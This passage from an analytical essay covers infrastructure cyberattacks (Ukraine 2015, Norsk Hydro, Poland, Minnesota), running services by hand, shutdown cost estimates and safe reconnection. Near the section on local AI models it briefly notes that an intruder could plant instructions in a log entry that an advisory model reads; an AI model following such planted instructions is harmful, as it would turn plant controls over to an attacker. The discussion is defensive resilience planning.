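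Offline cards and cash help because they don't depend on the switch at the moment of sale. Danmarks Nationalbank (2025) points out that cards, cash and bank transfers mostly operate independently of one another, so a country that maintains all three is unlikely to lose them together unless the power also fails. A country that replaces two foreign networks with a domestic switch and has no fallback could be more vulnerable to an attacker than it was before.

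No comparable substitute exists for the foreign networks that handle trade payments. China has gone further than most countries in using its own currency, yet it settles only 30% of its goods trade in yuan, according to a Goldman Sachs estimate that 凤凰网 cites. Most of the other 70% depends on banks that hold dollars, euros or other foreign money. Yuan payments also need a message to cross the border, so a full closure would stop nearly all of them.

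A government could keep a narrow channel open to pay for essential imports. Bank staff would read payment orders from the domestic system and retype them on separate machines connected to foreign banks, with no cable between the two. This might be practical because cross-border payments between banks are large and relatively few. If each of the 36,000 transactions that CIPS handled on an average day in March took ten minutes to retype and check, the work would take 6,000 hours, or 750 people on eight-hour shifts. Restricting the channel to food, fuel and medicine would require far fewer people. Staff would have to watch for forged orders and expensive typing errors, and foreign banks would still have to be willing to deal with the country.

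## Running essential services by hand

Bank clerks can retype payment orders that a network would otherwise carry. Staff in power, water and health services can also do by hand what networks normally do, and attackers have forced them to do so several times. The earliest large case, in Ukraine, is one of the most encouraging.

### Ukraine's power cut of December 2015

In 2015, staff at three regional electricity distributors in Ukraine opened infected email attachments. The attackers stole passwords from the office networks and used them to enter the control networks through the companies' remote-access connections, which apparently required only a username and password. The attackers may have spent six months or more studying the systems. This account comes from *Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* (2016), by SANS, an American training institute, and E-ISAC, the North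 American power industry's centre for sharing warnings.

On 23 December, at about 3:30 p.m., the attackers began opening circuit breakers, the heavy switches that connect power lines at a substation. *Inside the Ukrainian hack that put U.S. grid on high alert* (Sobczak and Behr, 2016) describes staff watching cursors move across their screens. The attackers had changed the passwords, so the staff couldn't log back in. According to CISA's *Cyber-Attack Against Ukrainian Critical Infrastructure*, the attackers struck all three companies within 30 minutes, and about 225,000 customers lost power.

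The attackers also tried to prevent a quick repair. They wiped computers, swamped one company's phone lines with thousands of calls and scheduled shutdowns of backup power supplies. They also ruined the converters that pass commands from the control room to substation equipment by loading faulty software into them. Even a company that got its computers working again couldn't have closed those breakers from the control room.

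After the attack on Ukraine's power grid, crews drove to the substations, switched the equipment from automatic to manual and closed the breakers by hand. SANS's *Confirmation of a Coordinated Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* reports that this restored all service within three to six hours. One company, Kyivoblenergo, lost 30 substations, which cut power to 80,000 customers, and restored service to all of them by 6:56 p.m.

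It isn't clear why the attackers didn't open the breakers again, but the main reason is probably that equipment in manual mode generally ignores remote commands. They had also cut off their own remote access to some substations by ruining the converters.

The companies then had to keep running the grid by hand. CISA's investigators found them still under "constrained operations" two months later, and Sobczak and Behr write that the worst-hit companies spent months in manual mode because they couldn't trust their networks. A local grid can run by hand because, as SANS points out, it keeps supplying power without its control system until something changes. But when a line fails, the dispatcher may learn of it from a customer's complaint and has to send someone to look.

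Ukraine had some luck, since the day was unusually mild for December, hospitals already kept generators, and people were used to power cuts. SANS and E-ISAC rate the effect on the national system as low. The crews' success is also weak evidence that they could handle a much wider attack, because these companies could concentrate on a few dozen substations while the rest of the country's grid worked normally.

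### What a crew needs on site

The equipment has to allow manual control. Substation switchgear usually has a selector with positions for remote and local control. If the selector physically breaks the circuit that carries remote commands, an attacker can't get around it with software. On newer equipment the selector may be a setting inside a digital device, and an attacker who controls that device might be able to change it. A large breaker also needs stored energy to close, often from a spring that an electric motor winds, so the crew needs either a charged battery for the motor or a hand crank.

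Closing the wrong breaker can kill someone who is repairing the line. Dispatchers therefore read out each instruction, the crew repeats it, and both write it down with the time. When the control screens are down, these written logs are the only record of which lines are live. The logs are of little use without a current diagram of the network, kept on paper because staff can't open a copy stored on a server that is down.

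Waterworks pumps often have a similar switch, with a "hand" setting that runs the pump whatever the controller does. The pump keeps running until somebody stops it, even if the water tower is overflowing. Staff have to read the level in the tower and test the chlorine with a portable kit. One person can look after several sites if the tower holds half a day's supply, but a town with almost no storage needs somebody at the pumps all the time.

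### Norsk Hydro's factories in 2019

In March 2019, attackers encrypted computers at Norsk Hydro, a Norwegian aluminium company. It had 35,000 employees in 40 countries and 170 plants, according to *Hackers hit Norsk Hydro with ransomware. The company responded with transparency*, an article on Microsoft's website (Briggs, 2019). The company shut down all its network links and servers, and its staff switched to paper. Some dug out old manuals and called in retired colleagues.

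The company published output figures during the recovery, which few victims do. A week after the attack, most operations were at normal capacity, according to Norsk Hydro's *Update on cyber attack March 26* (2019). The division that presses hot aluminium into shapes such as window frames and car parts did worse:

| Date in 2019 | Most of the extrusion division | Its Building Systems unit |
|---|---|---|
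| 26 March | 70–80% | Almost at a standstill |
| 27 March | not given | 20% |
| 28 March | 80–85% | 40–50% |
| 5 April | about 90% | about 75% |

*Ransomware taught key lessons*, from the Norwegian safety regulator Havtil, explains that most factories could keep working because production wasn't directly connected to the group's office systems. They had lost their customer lists and order books, though. Smelters hardly needed these because they make much the same metal every day. But extrusion plants press metal through shaped steel plates called dies, and the company had more than 50,000 of them. Without the orders, technicians didn't know what to make, according to BloombergQuint's *How to Survive a Ransomware Attack Without Paying The Ransom*. Employees phoned customers and asked them to resend their orders by text or to private email accounts, then printed the orders using old computers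 from a storeroom and carried them to the factory floor.

These are the company's own figures, and "normal" output took a lot of extra work. The smelting and rolling divisions were still reporting more manual operation than usual in April.

### Hospitals, customs offices and an airline

Ireland's public health service, the HSE, fared worse. On 14 May 2021, after ransomware had spread through its network, it switched off all its computer systems and disconnected from the internet. Hospital staff went back to pen and paper. According to PwC's independent review for the HSE, they had lost access to patient records, laboratory systems, email and the phone lines that ran over the network. Emergency care continued, but hospitals cancelled large numbers of appointments. The attackers handed over a decryption key after six days, but restoring nearly all the software took until September.

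In April 2022, an attack took the Costa Rican finance ministry's tax and customs systems offline. Customs officers processed goods on paper, which kept the borders open but caused long delays. The customs system didn't return until June. The president declared a national emergency in May, and at the end of that month a second attack forced the agency that runs the public hospitals to shut down its digital patient records.

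Aeroflot, Russia's largest airline, cancelled more than 100 flights after an attack on 28 July 2025. The hackers claimed to have destroyed about 7,000 servers. The airline said it was flying most of its timetable again the next day, which suggests the damage was smaller than the hackers claimed or that Aeroflot had usable copies of its data. The case is weak evidence for manual operation, because nobody outside the company has established how much its staff did by hand during the recovery.

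Hospitals and customs offices can keep working on paper, but slowly, because each patient or container needs its own information. If a hospital laboratory produces 5,000 results a day, and phoning each one through and writing it down takes three minutes, the work takes 250 hours a day. That is enough to occupy about 31 extra people on eight-hour shifts, not counting the time needed to check for mistakes.

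### Poland's energy sites in December 2025

On 29 December 2025, during snowstorms, attackers damaged control equipment at at least 30 Polish wind and solar farms. The *Energy Sector Incident Report* from CERT Polska, one of the country's national incident-response teams, describes how they got in through internet-facing devices that required only a password. In many cases they then used factory-set logins to ruin the controllers behind those devices. The grid companies lost contact with the farms, which kept generating power. The same day, the attackers tried to wipe the computers of a plant that heats the homes of nearly half a million customers, but security software blocked them.

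A smaller heating plant, which supplies about 50,000 residents, had a narrower escape. CERT Polska (2026) disclosed this attack only in August, after an investigation of more than three months. According to its *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident*, the attacker became active in the plant's network at about 5:30 a.m., switched controllers to "stop" and locked them with a password. A steam turbine and the system that treats the plant's process water shut down at around 7:00.

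By about 7:30 the operators had begun resetting the controllers and reloading their programs from backups, and no customers lost heat or electricity. The attacker stayed in the network until 10:10 and could perhaps have stopped the turbine again. The staff didn't know this and first assumed that one of the contractors doing maintenance that day had made a mistake.

Both outcomes were good, but neither tested manual operation much. The farms could run unattended as long as the wind blew and nothing broke. The heating plant recovered because people on site could reach the controllers and had copies of the programs. At an unstaffed substation in a snowstorm, recovery would have had to wait until somebody drove there.

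### Minnesota's water systems in July 2026

The attack on 26 and 27 July 2026 hit more than 30 community water systems in Minnesota. Four towns have described what happened, according to The Hacker News' *Coordinated Cyberattack Targets 30+ Minnesota Water Systems as One Plant Goes Offline* (2026). Braham's treatment plant went offline, and the town asked residents to use as little water as possible until the plant was running again. Plymouth lost its mobile data connection to two water towers and several sewage pumping stations, and ran them by hand. South St. Paul and Maple Plain kept their services running after the attack affected their automated controls.

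WaterWorld's *Multiple Minnesota water utilities investigate coordinated cyberattack* reports that Braham's outage lasted nearly two hours, with no physical damage. It dates the outage to 13 July, which doesn't match the state's account. The Blaze's *Now that everything is computer, it only takes one disgruntled employee* (2026), an opinion piece, mentions pressure loss and flooding without naming a town. Flooding is plausible where a pump keeps running and nobody is watching the water level.

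Small towns could run their water by hand in 2026, at least for a short time. But only four of the more than 30 Minnesota utilities attacked have said how they coped, and a utility that managed well has more reason to talk about it. The state was still working out how many systems had been disrupted. In Help Net Security's *Coordinated cyberattack hits more than 30 Minnesota water utilities* (2026), a CISA official urges operators to plan for running services either by hand or through a spare control system. A spare system may suit a town with two water workers better.

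### Why some services kept most of their output

| Case | Scale | Disruption | Output kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ukraine, 2015 | About 225,000 customers | Up to six hours without power, then months without normal control | Full supply after the breakers closed |
| Norsk Hydro, 2019 | 170 plants | Several weeks | Nearly all metal production, at first almost none in Building Systems |
| Irish health service, 2021 | The whole public service | About four months | Emergency care, with many appointments cancelled |
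| Costa Rica, 2022 | Tax, customs and public hospitals | Weeks to about two months | Trade and care continued with long delays |
| Aeroflot, 2025 | A national airline | Mostly one day | Most flights by the next day |
| Polish wind and solar farms, 2025 | 30 or more sites | Loss of remote control | All generation |
| Polish heating plant, 2025 | About 50,000 residents | A short stoppage | Full supply to customers |
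| Minnesota, 2026 | More than 30 water systems | Nearly two hours at Braham | Water service in the other three towns that reported |

Most of the services that ran near full output needed few new instructions. A closed breaker stays closed and a smelter keeps smelting, so a handful of people can make the few decisions needed each day. Hospitals and extrusion plants need new information for every patient or order, and without it they may do very little even when all their machines work.

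An attacker who only takes away control of a simple process does much less harm than one who also changes its state. In Ukraine the attackers did both, but customers lost power only because they opened the breakers. The Polish farms lost their controls but maintained their output.

Even so, an operator may decide to shut down when it can't see what its equipment is doing. Hammer, a blogger who reviews American infrastructure incidents, describes a gas company that lost its control-room screens to ransomware in February 2020. The company kept control of its equipment but closed its pipeline for about two days. That seems sensible for high-pressure gas, where an unnoticed fault can cause an explosion. A water company can usually take more risk, because a tower running low gives hours of warning.

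Published cases probably make manual operation look somewhat better than it is. Most lasted hours or days, and the victims could get help from people whose own systems still worked. Norsk Hydro's staff could text customers and buy supplies in ordinary shops, but an attack on a whole country might have made both impossible.

### Reaching crews when the networks fail

When 30 substations lose power, the dispatcher has to talk to every crew. The attackers in Ukraine flooded the phone lines of only one company, but SANS and E-ISAC advise utilities to set up alternative communications for essential work because the next attacker may target communications more directly.

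Mobile phones should keep working when the state closes its international gateways if the operator keeps its central systems inside the country, but they are much less likely to survive a break in the domestic network. To make a call, a phone contacts the nearest mast, which passes the request to the operator's core network, usually in one central place. The core checks who the subscriber is and sets up the connection, and a separate central system handles the call. If an attacker cuts an area off from the core, people there can't call each other, even when their phones are in range of the same working mast.

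In *Making Cellular Networks Crisis-Proof*, Janzen and Hollick (2025) call a cut-off area an "island" and examine whether 5G networks could serve one. For most purposes, the networks can't. The 5G standards let operators place the part of the network that carries users' data in each region, but a phone can't start using it without reaching the control functions, which are normally central. Text messages and emergency calls also depend on central systems, and most apps fail because their servers are outside the island.

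To work as an island, a region would need its own copies of the control functions, the subscriber database and the calling system, and local servers for any messaging app people are supposed to use. Operators could run most of this as software on ordinary servers, but the subscriber database holds the secret keys that identify each phone, so every extra copy would be another target for a spy. Janzen and Hollick propose this design for 6G, the next generation of networks, so it won't help a utility in the next few years.

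Older technology is better for communication between crews. Two people with handheld radios can talk directly over a few kilometres without any network, and a relay station on a hill, with batteries and a generator, extends the range to a district. Shortwave radio can link regions. Attackers can jam radio, but they need a transmitter within range, which puts them or their equipment at risk. Satellite phones work almost anywhere, but they depend on a company that is usually foreign.

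Attackers can also break in through a backup link for machines. The attacker reached the smaller Polish heating plant from a wind farm, through a private mobile network that the grid company used to communicate with remote equipment. The network let any connected device contact any other, and a controller at the plant still had its factory password. CERT Polska recommends blocking contact between devices and trusting such a network no more than the internet. A voice-only radio avoids this problem because it isn't connected to the pumps or breakers.

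### How many people it takes

Suppose a power company has 400 substations and wants one two-person crew for every four. It needs 100 crews, or 200 people, on duty at any time. Three eight-hour shifts bring that to 600 people a day:

400 ÷ 4 × 2 × 3 = 600

Adding 40% for leave, illness and days off gives 840. Even that is tight, because five-day weeks would use up the whole allowance, leaving nothing for leave or illness. In an emergency, 840 people could cover the work by working six days a week, though probably not for three months.

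A crew of this kind could restore its area in 100 minutes by switching all four substations, if each takes ten minutes and each drive between them takes 20. If only 20 crews were on duty, each would have 20 substations and need nearly ten hours. At four substations per crew, Kyivoblenergo's 30 substations would need eight crews, so a company with ordinary repair staff could manage an attack of that size. The danger is an attack on every substation at once. The attack on Poland was already partly automated, and AI could let one group operate in hundreds of networks at the same time, while the number of crews stays the same.

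Few companies have close to 840 people ready for this. CERT Polska notes that substations connecting wind or solar farms typically have no staff, and saving labour was one reason for remote control. The United States has roughly 55,000 transmission substations, which would need about 115,000 people at the example's ratio of 2.1 each. Fewer than 30,000 Americans repair substation and relay equipment for a living. The country also has around 120,000 power-line workers who could operate breakers, with training if needed, but in a crisis they would have lines to repair.

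A power company can reduce the number of qualified switchers it needs by permanently staffing only its most important substations. If 100 of its 400 substations supply the hospitals, waterworks and telephone exchanges, it could staff those with 50 two-person crews covering two each, and send a few mobile crews to the others. It could also train meter readers, retired employees and soldiers to act as the second person, who repeats instructions and keeps the log, so that each crew needs only one qualified switcher.

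### Are manual skills disappearing?

People who study these attacks often warn that automation is eroding the ability to work without it. SANS praised the Ukrainian crews but added that utilities that rely more on automation might not be able to restore large parts of their systems by hand. OT Security Notes (2026), a set of university lecture notes, credits the design of the Ukrainian grid, which allowed crews to override the controls manually. Hammer writes that two people can now run a plant that used to need six. He gives no source, but the claim fits how small waterworks operate.

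Some operators can still run essential services by hand. American towns ran water equipment manually in 2026, as did the operators of a pumping station near Aliquippa, Pennsylvania, after a hack in 2023. Staff there use hand controls during repairs, and power line crews switch equipment on site after storms, so both get practice through their routine work. US rules also require pipeline companies to rehearse manual operation.

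A shortage of people who can run a plant by hand is a more convincing worry than the skill disappearing altogether. If two workers at a plant know how, the plant still has the skill, but two people can't cover every shift for a week. Norsk Hydro's need for retired employees in 2019 also suggests a shortage. Some of those retirees won't be available in 2030, and their replacements may never have run the plant without screens.

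Nobody seems to have measured any of this across an industry. A regulator could do so fairly cheaply. It would pick a few sites without warning, order the company to switch off remote control there for a day, and record how long crews took to arrive, how many mistakes they made, whether the paper diagrams were correct and which breakers were missing their cranks. Repeating the exercise at night and over a week would show how quickly the company runs out of people.

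### Services that have no manual form

Some services can no longer be run by hand. Telephone operators once connected calls by plugging in cables, but a modern network identifies phones and routes data entirely in software, far too fast for people to take over. If the core network fails, staff can only repair it or switch to other equipment. A government should therefore protect and duplicate telecoms networks.

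Supermarket deliveries are a less extreme case. Computers calculate each day what thousands of products every shop needs, and shops keep little stock because deliveries are frequent. Staff couldn't do those calculations on paper, but they could send each shop a fixed load of bread, milk, rice and other basics, based on its size. A warehouse could do this from a printed list, though shoppers would lose most of their choice and some food would go to the wrong places. The list has to be prepared beforehand, because after the failure nobody can look up how much each shop normally sells.

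Power grids with a lot of solar and wind power are harder to run by hand than older ones. Supply has to match demand from second to second. In an older grid, a dispatcher could telephone a few dozen large power stations and ask them to raise or lower their output, and the stations' governors made the second-to-second adjustments automatically. A grid with thousands of small generators depends on forecasts, live readings and remote commands.

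If such a grid had a surplus of 2,000 megawatts on a sunny Sunday, all from one-megawatt solar farms, crews would have to disconnect 2,000 farms. If each crew could cover four farms in 100 minutes, disconnecting them all in that time would take 1,000 people, and clouds might arrive before they finished. The crews could not disconnect the panels on the roofs of houses. When the sun went down, they would have to return to reconnect every farm.

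Losing control of 30 farms didn't threaten the Polish grid, and CERT Polska says that even losing their entire output wouldn't have made it unstable that day. The risk could be greater in a country with much more solar power, or if an attack hit thousands of sites. Many newer solar inverters reduce their output without a network connection when the grid's frequency rises too far, which partly makes up for the loss of remote control, provided the attacker hasn't changed their settings. Grid operators could also keep some hydroelectric or gas-fired stations staffed and ready, and disconnect the largest solar farms first while those stations absorb the smaller changes.

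## Staying disconnected, repairing and reconnecting

Services that people run by hand run short of staff within days or weeks. Disconnected computers deteriorate more slowly and less visibly. They keep working with the software, spare parts and knowledge of threats that the operator had when the links closed, while attackers elsewhere keep learning. A government that stays disconnected for months has to find substitutes for the updates, parts and threat information it no longer receives, bear the loss of business and prepare to reconnect safely.

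### What runs down over three months

Software updates are the most obvious loss. In June 2026, FIRST, an international association of incident-response teams, raised its forecast of software flaws published that year from 59,427 to about 66,000, partly because AI is helping people find them, according to a bulletin from Taiwan's digital ministry. At that rate, about 16,500 flaws become public every three months. About 7% of the flaws published in 2026 seem realistically exploitable, or more than 1,100 every three months. A waterworks uses only a few of the affected products, but an attacker could look up which fixes it had missed.

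Those flaws do little harm until the links reopen or someone brings in an infected memory stick. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) warns that the machines that scan removable media for malware may stop receiving updates too. A scanner last updated in March may miss new malware in May. Staff can bring in new detection files on write-once discs, but someone outside has to prepare them on a clean computer.

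Spare parts run out less predictably. Suppose a water company has 200 controllers and each fails once in ten years on average. It should expect five failures in three months, but with five spares it has a 38% chance of needing more. With nine spares, the chance falls to about 3%. This assumes that failures are independent, which they aren't if an attacker ruins 60 controllers in one night. The company would then compete with every other victim for the same parts and engineers. The Australian agency advises operators to check beforehand whether their contracts give them priority.

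Years of isolation can do more damage than months. An analyst quoted by WHMI (2026) blames Iran's digital isolation for its outdated systems and missing security tools. Sanctions have also contributed, so Iran's case isn't a measure of what a temporary defensive closure would do.

### What a local AI model could replace

A country that closes its gateways also loses security tools that run abroad, including the strongest AI models, which mostly run in their developers' data centres. It could instead run an open-weight model on its own computers, even inside an air-gapped plant. The best of these models were four to seven months behind closed ones in the UK institute's cyber tests, so they could still help a defender.

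| What the plant loses | What a local AI model could do | What it couldn't replace |
|---|---|---|
| AI tools hosted abroad | Read logs, review code, compare controller programs with trusted copies | The newest models' extra ability |
| A supplier's remote advice | Search manuals and old fault reports, suggest tests | The supplier's own records, or a person who can fix the machine |
| Software updates | Suggest settings that make a known flaw harder to exploit | The supplier's tested and signed update |
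| Malware-detection files | Point out unusual behaviour | Samples of new malware |
| Outside warnings | Look for patterns in the country's own incidents | News of attacks in other countries |
| Cloud services | Help staff write simple substitutes | Data stored only in the cloud |
| Spare parts | Estimate how many to stock | The parts |

The model also falls further behind during isolation. If it is four to seven months behind its foreign competitors at the start of a three-month isolation, and they keep improving at the same pace, it will be seven to ten months behind at the end. A newer model fits on a portable drive, so staff could bring one in, with the same checks as for any other file. The computers to run it are bulkier and harder to buy in a crisis.

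Operators should let such a model advise people but not let it change pump settings. An intruder could plant instructions in a log entry that the model will read, and nobody outside would be watching if the model followed them.

### Unofficial connections

The longer people go without the internet, the harder they try to get it back. During Iran's wartime shutdown, some paid up to $20 a gigabyte for connections on an underground market, though average monthly pay is only $200–300, according to ASL19's *The Myth of 'Domestic Internet' in Iran* (2026). Satellite terminals are a bigger problem for a government that wants to close its network. According to Digital Impact Lab's *Iran Digital Pulse, September 2026* (2026), an Iranian deputy communications minister said in September 2026 that if Starlink spread widely, the state would have to cut the electricity to keep people offline. Cutting the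 electricity would defeat the purpose for a country that disconnects to protect its power supply.

In a plant, people usually have more innocent reasons for connecting an isolated network to the internet. An engineer fixing a broken pump might connect a phone to the maintenance laptop to download a manual, which links the control network to the internet. Tests from outside may miss this link because mobile networks often block incoming connections but allow outgoing ones. Operators therefore also need to test from inside by having each machine try to reach an outside address.

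Rules against such connections work better if staff have a permitted alternative. A plant could keep one online computer in a separate room, with someone on every shift who looks things up, checks the files and copies them to a disc. That would cost a few salaries, much less than searching the whole plant after a mistake.

### What Iran's shutdown cost

The best-known estimate of the cost of Iran's 2026 wartime shutdown is $30–40 million a day in direct losses and $70–80 million a day including indirect ones. It came from a business representative, Afshin Kolahi, who heads a commission at Iran's Chamber of Commerce, and not from the government. ASL19's *The Economic Impact of Internet Shutdowns in Iran* (2026) quotes his remarks of 12 April, in which he said the indirect losses were about as large as the direct ones. RFE/RL's *Internet Shutdown Adds To The Costs Of War For Iranians* gives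 $70–80 million as the indirect damage alone, which seems to be a misreading.

Over 88 days, Kolahi's daily figures add up to about $2.6–3.5 billion in direct losses and $6.2–7.0 billion in all. The International Monetary Fund estimates Iran's annual output at about $371 billion, so the total would be 1.7–1.9% of that. But Kolahi didn't explain how he got the daily figures, and multiplying them by 88 assumes that every day costs the same, although some firms find ways around a shutdown after a few weeks and others run out of money and close for good. Kolahi said 300,000 to 500,000 people in small internet-dependent businesses could lose their jobs.

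Other Iranian estimates vary a great deal, partly because they measure different things:

| Source | Estimated loss per day | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Hashemi, communications minister | $3.5–5 million | The core of the digital economy |
| Hashemi | $32–50 million | The wider economy, including side effects |
| Chitsaz, deputy minister | $14.1 million | Direct losses in the digital sector |
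| Ashtiani, computer trade guild | $10–15 million or $30–35 million | Direct, indirect and missed business in the lower version |
| Kolahi, Chamber of Commerce | $30–40 million | Direct losses |
| Kolahi | $70–80 million | Direct and indirect losses |
| Factnameh, a fact-checking site | About $41 million | The entire output of the digital economy |

Sattar Hashemi's January estimates cover the earlier shutdown, during the protests. He put the wider damage at 5,000 billion tomans a day. CE Report's *Iran’s economy faces massive losses amid prolonged internet shutdown* converts this to $34.5 million, and Baghishov (2026), in *Iran tallies financial toll of widespread internet blackouts*, to about $50 million. ASL19 gets $38 million at the central bank's exchange rate and $32 million at the market rate. The exchange rate alone changes the result by more than half. Ehsan Chitsaz's lower figure,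 from Iran Daily's *Deputy minister*, leaves out traditional businesses that use digital tools, though he said they suffered as well.

Coverage of Abbas Ashtiani's estimate shows how unreliable a single press report can be. Iran Daily's *Shutdown shock* reports that he told the state news agency IRNA that losses were at least $10–15 million a day and close to $1 billion altogether. bne IntelliNews' *Iran’s internet curbs cost digital economy $1bn since late February* (2026) also cites IRNA and gives the same total, but puts daily losses at $30–35 million. Neither daily figure matches the total, since fifty days of losses would come to $500–750 million at the first rate and at least $1.5 billion at the second.

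Factnameh's method is the only one of these that a reader can check. It multiplies Iran's daily output of $1,016 million by the digital economy's share, about 4%, which gives $40.6 million a day. This assumes that the digital economy stops completely and everything else is unaffected. But domestic apps kept working for part of the shutdown, which makes the estimate too high, and ordinary shops lost sales too, which makes it too low. Nobody knows whether these errors cancel out.

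None of these figures separates the effects of the shutdown from those of the war. A shop in Tehran that sold less in March may have lost customers because its website was down, because people had left the city or because they were saving money. Exempting businesses from a shutdown may recover less of the lost trade than a government expects. Mehdi Omidvar, a spokesman for Iran's shopkeepers and trades, said at the same meeting as Kolahi that an online seller with a connection still can't sell to customers without one.

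### Why shutdown calculators disagree

*The Cost of Internet Shutdowns in 2025*, by Top10VPN, gives the largest estimate for Russia, $11.9 billion for that year's restrictions. Top10VPN reviews VPNs, so it benefits when people worry about shutdowns. Chatham House says Moscow's shutdown of nearly three weeks in March 2026 cost local businesses up to 1 billion roubles (£9.4 million) a day. The total would be about £190 million at most, mostly borne by couriers, taxis and shops.

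Much of the difference comes from what Top10VPN counts as a shutdown. About $3.7 billion of its total is for a measure that let only the first 16 kilobytes or so of many Western websites load, which Top10VPN treated as a full outage of those sites. It also counts overlapping restrictions separately, for example when people lose mobile internet and social media at the same time. It stops counting a social media ban after a year because it assumes users have moved to other platforms. Russia's estimated loss of $21.6 billion in 2022 was mostly due to such bans, which are no longer counted.

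Top10VPN uses the *Cost of Shutdown Tool* from NetBlocks, the monitoring group. The tool applies published formulas to economic data for 2020, and NetBlocks calls the results "rough estimates". For the G20 countries, which include Russia, the November 2021 version raises the assumed size of the digital economy by 10% for every year since the original formula appeared in 2016. If those increases compound, the assumed digital economy is 2.4 times as large by 2025, regardless of what has happened in Russia.

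The Internet Society (2025), a non-profit organization, takes a different approach in its NetLoss calculator. Governments often shut the internet down during unrest, which itself harms the economy, so a simple before-and-after comparison would attribute too much of the harm to the shutdown. NetLoss first uses conflicts, elections and earlier shutdowns to predict how long shutdowns last, and then estimates how output changes with that predicted length. This is better in principle, but it relies on the assumption that elections affect the economy only through shutdowns. That is doubtful, since companies may also put off investments until they know who has won.

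The Internet Society illustrates its formula with a ten-day total shutdown in India:

0.0000085 × 100 × (annual output ÷ 365) × 10 days × 0.35 ≈ $83 million

The first number is the estimated effect of shutdowns on output, and 0.35 is the share of that year's shutdowns that were national or regional. The loss is about 0.03% of ten days' output, compared with the 4% that Factnameh assumes for Iran. Part of the gap comes from the 0.35, which makes little sense for a single shutdown known to be total. Without it, the loss is still only 0.085%, about 1/47 of Factnameh's figure. A long national closure probably causes a much larger loss than NetLoss estimates, because past shutdowns were mostly shorter or smaller. The Internet Society's *Netloss Calculator* also warns that it doesn't distinguish national from regional shutdowns, so it is a poor guide to Russia's shutdowns.

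A government planning a closure would learn more by asking its largest companies what would stop on the first day, after a week and after a month. All these estimates are for cutting the public off from the internet. Isolating the control systems of power and water costs far less, since shops, couriers and exporters stay online.

### Rebuilding from trusted copies

Before reconnecting, an operator has to decide whether it can trust its own machines. A search for hidden access helps, but it can't settle the matter. Suppose there is a 30% chance that an intruder is inside a plant, and a search would find such an intruder 60% of the time. If the search finds nothing, the chance that one is there falls only to about 15%:

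0.3 × 0.4 ÷ (0.3 × 0.4 + 0.7) ≈ 0.15

If searches of 100 similar plants all found nothing, about 15 of the plants would still have an intruder. If the intruders used superior AI to hide, the searches might catch only 20% of them, and about 26 of the 100 plants would still have one. This is a good reason to rebuild the most important systems even after a search finds nothing.

The Australian Signals Directorate (2025) recommends rebuilding when operators doubt that they have removed an intruder or can no longer trust their normal backups. Operators should test their offline copies beforehand. The copies should include each device's firmware and settings as well as its programs, because wiping a disk leaves altered firmware in place. The agency also advises operators to store spare equipment near where they will need it. With enough spares, engineers can build a clean control system next to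 the old one, which keeps the water running until they switch over at night.

Choosing which copy to restore is hard. If an intruder got in 14 months ago, every copy made since then is suspect, and a 15-month-old copy lacks all the changes engineers have made since. To use the older copy, they would have to repeat those changes from written records. Few plants keep good enough records for that, so engineers may have to inspect a newer copy line by line, perhaps with a local AI model to point out differences.

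Rebuilding can also take longer than planned. After the attacks on Iran's banks in June 2026, the head of the state company that runs the card network blamed the slow recovery partly on old IBM mainframes that can take weeks to restart. Customers still had trouble more than three weeks after the first attack, according to Filterwatch's *From Partial Internet Restoration to Tighter Control Over Data Centers* (2026). A rehearsal that ends once staff have found the backup discs wouldn't reveal such a delay.

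Next, the operator has to install the updates it missed. Staff download them outside the disconnected network, check the maker's digital signature, try them on spare equipment and carry them in. They should update the firewalls and encrypting devices at the boundary first, because an attacker can reach these as soon as a link opens. Some products will never get an update. In the trade magazine POWER, Leo Simonovich of Siemens Energy, which supplies the power industry, expects "a glut of unsupported software and firmware" in 2026 as makers concentrate on fixing newer versions. A plant should replace such equipment or leave it disconnected.

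### Opening the links in stages

Reconnection is dangerous because several risks arise at once. Software that an attacker planted earlier can contact its controller again, and attackers can exploit any flaw the operator failed to fix. Tired staff are changing hundreds of settings, so they can easily overlook a change made by an intruder. If the government has announced the date, an attacker can prepare for it, perhaps by tampering with an update that every utility will install that week.

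Operators can reduce these risks by reopening links in roughly the reverse of the order in which they closed them. They can restore one-way readings from the plant first, then links to neighbouring utilities and the company's own offices, and remote access for suppliers last. Before opening anything, staff can connect the plant to an imitation internet, a computer that answers any outgoing request and records it. The record will show any attempt by planted software to contact its controller. But if a program calls out only once every 30 days, a week of watching has a 23% chance of catching it, and staff would need to watch for the full 30 days to be certain.

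A government should stagger the reopening of whole sectors too. If it reconnects three waterworks in the first week and one of them starts behaving strangely, the rest are still safe and the investigators have one plant to examine. Reconnecting them all at once could leave the same few specialists to handle hundreds of intrusions.

Iran also reopened in part, but apparently for other reasons. Filterwatch's *Network Monitoring May 2026* (2026) reports that international traffic had risen by 28 May to about 60% of its level before the January shutdown, although other monitors reported that 86% of network capacity was back. Traffic was still well below normal on 24 June. The authorities made stable connections for data centres conditional on customer identity checks, which help to find people who run VPNs but do little to find an intruder who uses a legitimate customer's server.

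The attack on four Iranian banks came 18 days after the reopening, and supporters of tighter controls blamed the restored connections. The communications ministry rejected this. Filterwatch notes that nobody has published a technical report, so the public evidence can't settle the dispute. If the intruders were already inside the banks' systems before the shutdown, the banks needed to rebuild those systems before reconnecting, and a longer shutdown would only have postponed the attack.

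Iran also had not agreed on who could reopen the network. Two days after connections began to return, a member of parliament said that restoring unrestricted access would break the law, according to Arab Times (2026). A government should name the person who can order reconnection in the same document that names who can cut the links. The utility shouldn't decide alone, since it loses money every day it stays isolated. It could certify that it has finished its checks, and a national cyber security agency could then approve each stage. But any shift engineer who sees something wrong should be able to cut the links again without asking.

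### Keeping copies abroad

In 2022 Ukraine moved government data abroad, which is almost the opposite of isolating itself. The government had kept its data on servers inside the country, many of them in government buildings. On 17 February, a week before Russia's full-scale invasion, parliament allowed state bodies to move data to commercial clouds. Amazon sent suitcase-sized storage devices through Poland, officials copied state registers onto them, and the company loaded the data into its data centres abroad. Microsoft took in other systems. Microsoft says an early Russian missile strike targeted a government data centre. Both companies have an interest in presenting the move as a success, but a missile strike on Kyiv can't destroy a copy stored in another country.

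Estonia prepared in peacetime by placing copies of its most important registers on its own servers in a government data centre in Luxembourg, under a 2017 agreement. The arrangement is called a data embassy because the premises have protection similar to an embassy's, and Luxembourg's officials can't enter without Estonia's permission. If an invader occupied Estonia, its government could still use the copies to prove who its citizens were and who owned which house.

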